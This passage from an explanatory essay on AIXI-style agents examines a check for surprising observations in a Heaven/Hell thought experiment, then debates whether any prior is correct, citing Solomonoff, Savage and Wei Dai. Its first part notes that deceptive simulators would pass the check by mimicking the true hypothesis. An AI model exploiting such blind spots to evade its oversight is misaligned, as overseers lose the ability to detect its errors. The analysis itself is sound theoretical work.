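The check is less useful with the original prior, which gave Heaven a probability of 5%. Under that prior, the probability of seeing no tails never falls below 5%, however many heads come up. After ten heads it is about 5.1%, which is not quite low enough for a warning, although the agent by then gives Heaven a probability of about 98%.

Without the coin, neither version of the check can produce a warning while the agent plays safe, because the agent sees nothing surprising. Xu's simulators would also pass the check, as long as they output exactly what the true hypothesis predicts.

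### Is there a correct prior?

There may be no right prior if neither mathematics nor data can identify one. *From AGI to ASI* calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice" and says it has a mathematical motivation from first principles. This is a fair defence of giving more weight to simpler environments, but it does not settle which language should measure simplicity, and that choice determines what our agent does.

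Others see no need for an objective choice. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Ray Solomonoff, who invented Solomonoff induction, found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He thought a prior should be subjective. Neth cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who was not troubled that honest people who reason correctly might still disagree. But on that view, our agent's 0.95 would also be acceptable.

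The participants in the 2015 discussion disagreed about this too. One believed in a true, perhaps unknowable, measure of complexity by which 16 would be simpler than 13. The participant who judged priors by the probability they give to the actual world denied that any prior is correct. If the agent is in Heaven, a prior of 0.5 for Heaven is ten times as good as our agent's by that participant's standard, but the agent could not make that comparison without already knowing it was there.

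Wei Dai suggested that even if no prior is correct for everyone, there might be one that is right for an agent's builders, which they could somehow extract from their own beliefs. An agent with that prior would explore about as much as its builders thought reasonable, without being forced to. He also considered a weaker goal, a "semi-good" prior that would reliably turn into a good one after some forced exploration. As far as he knew, nobody had proposed a semi-good prior.
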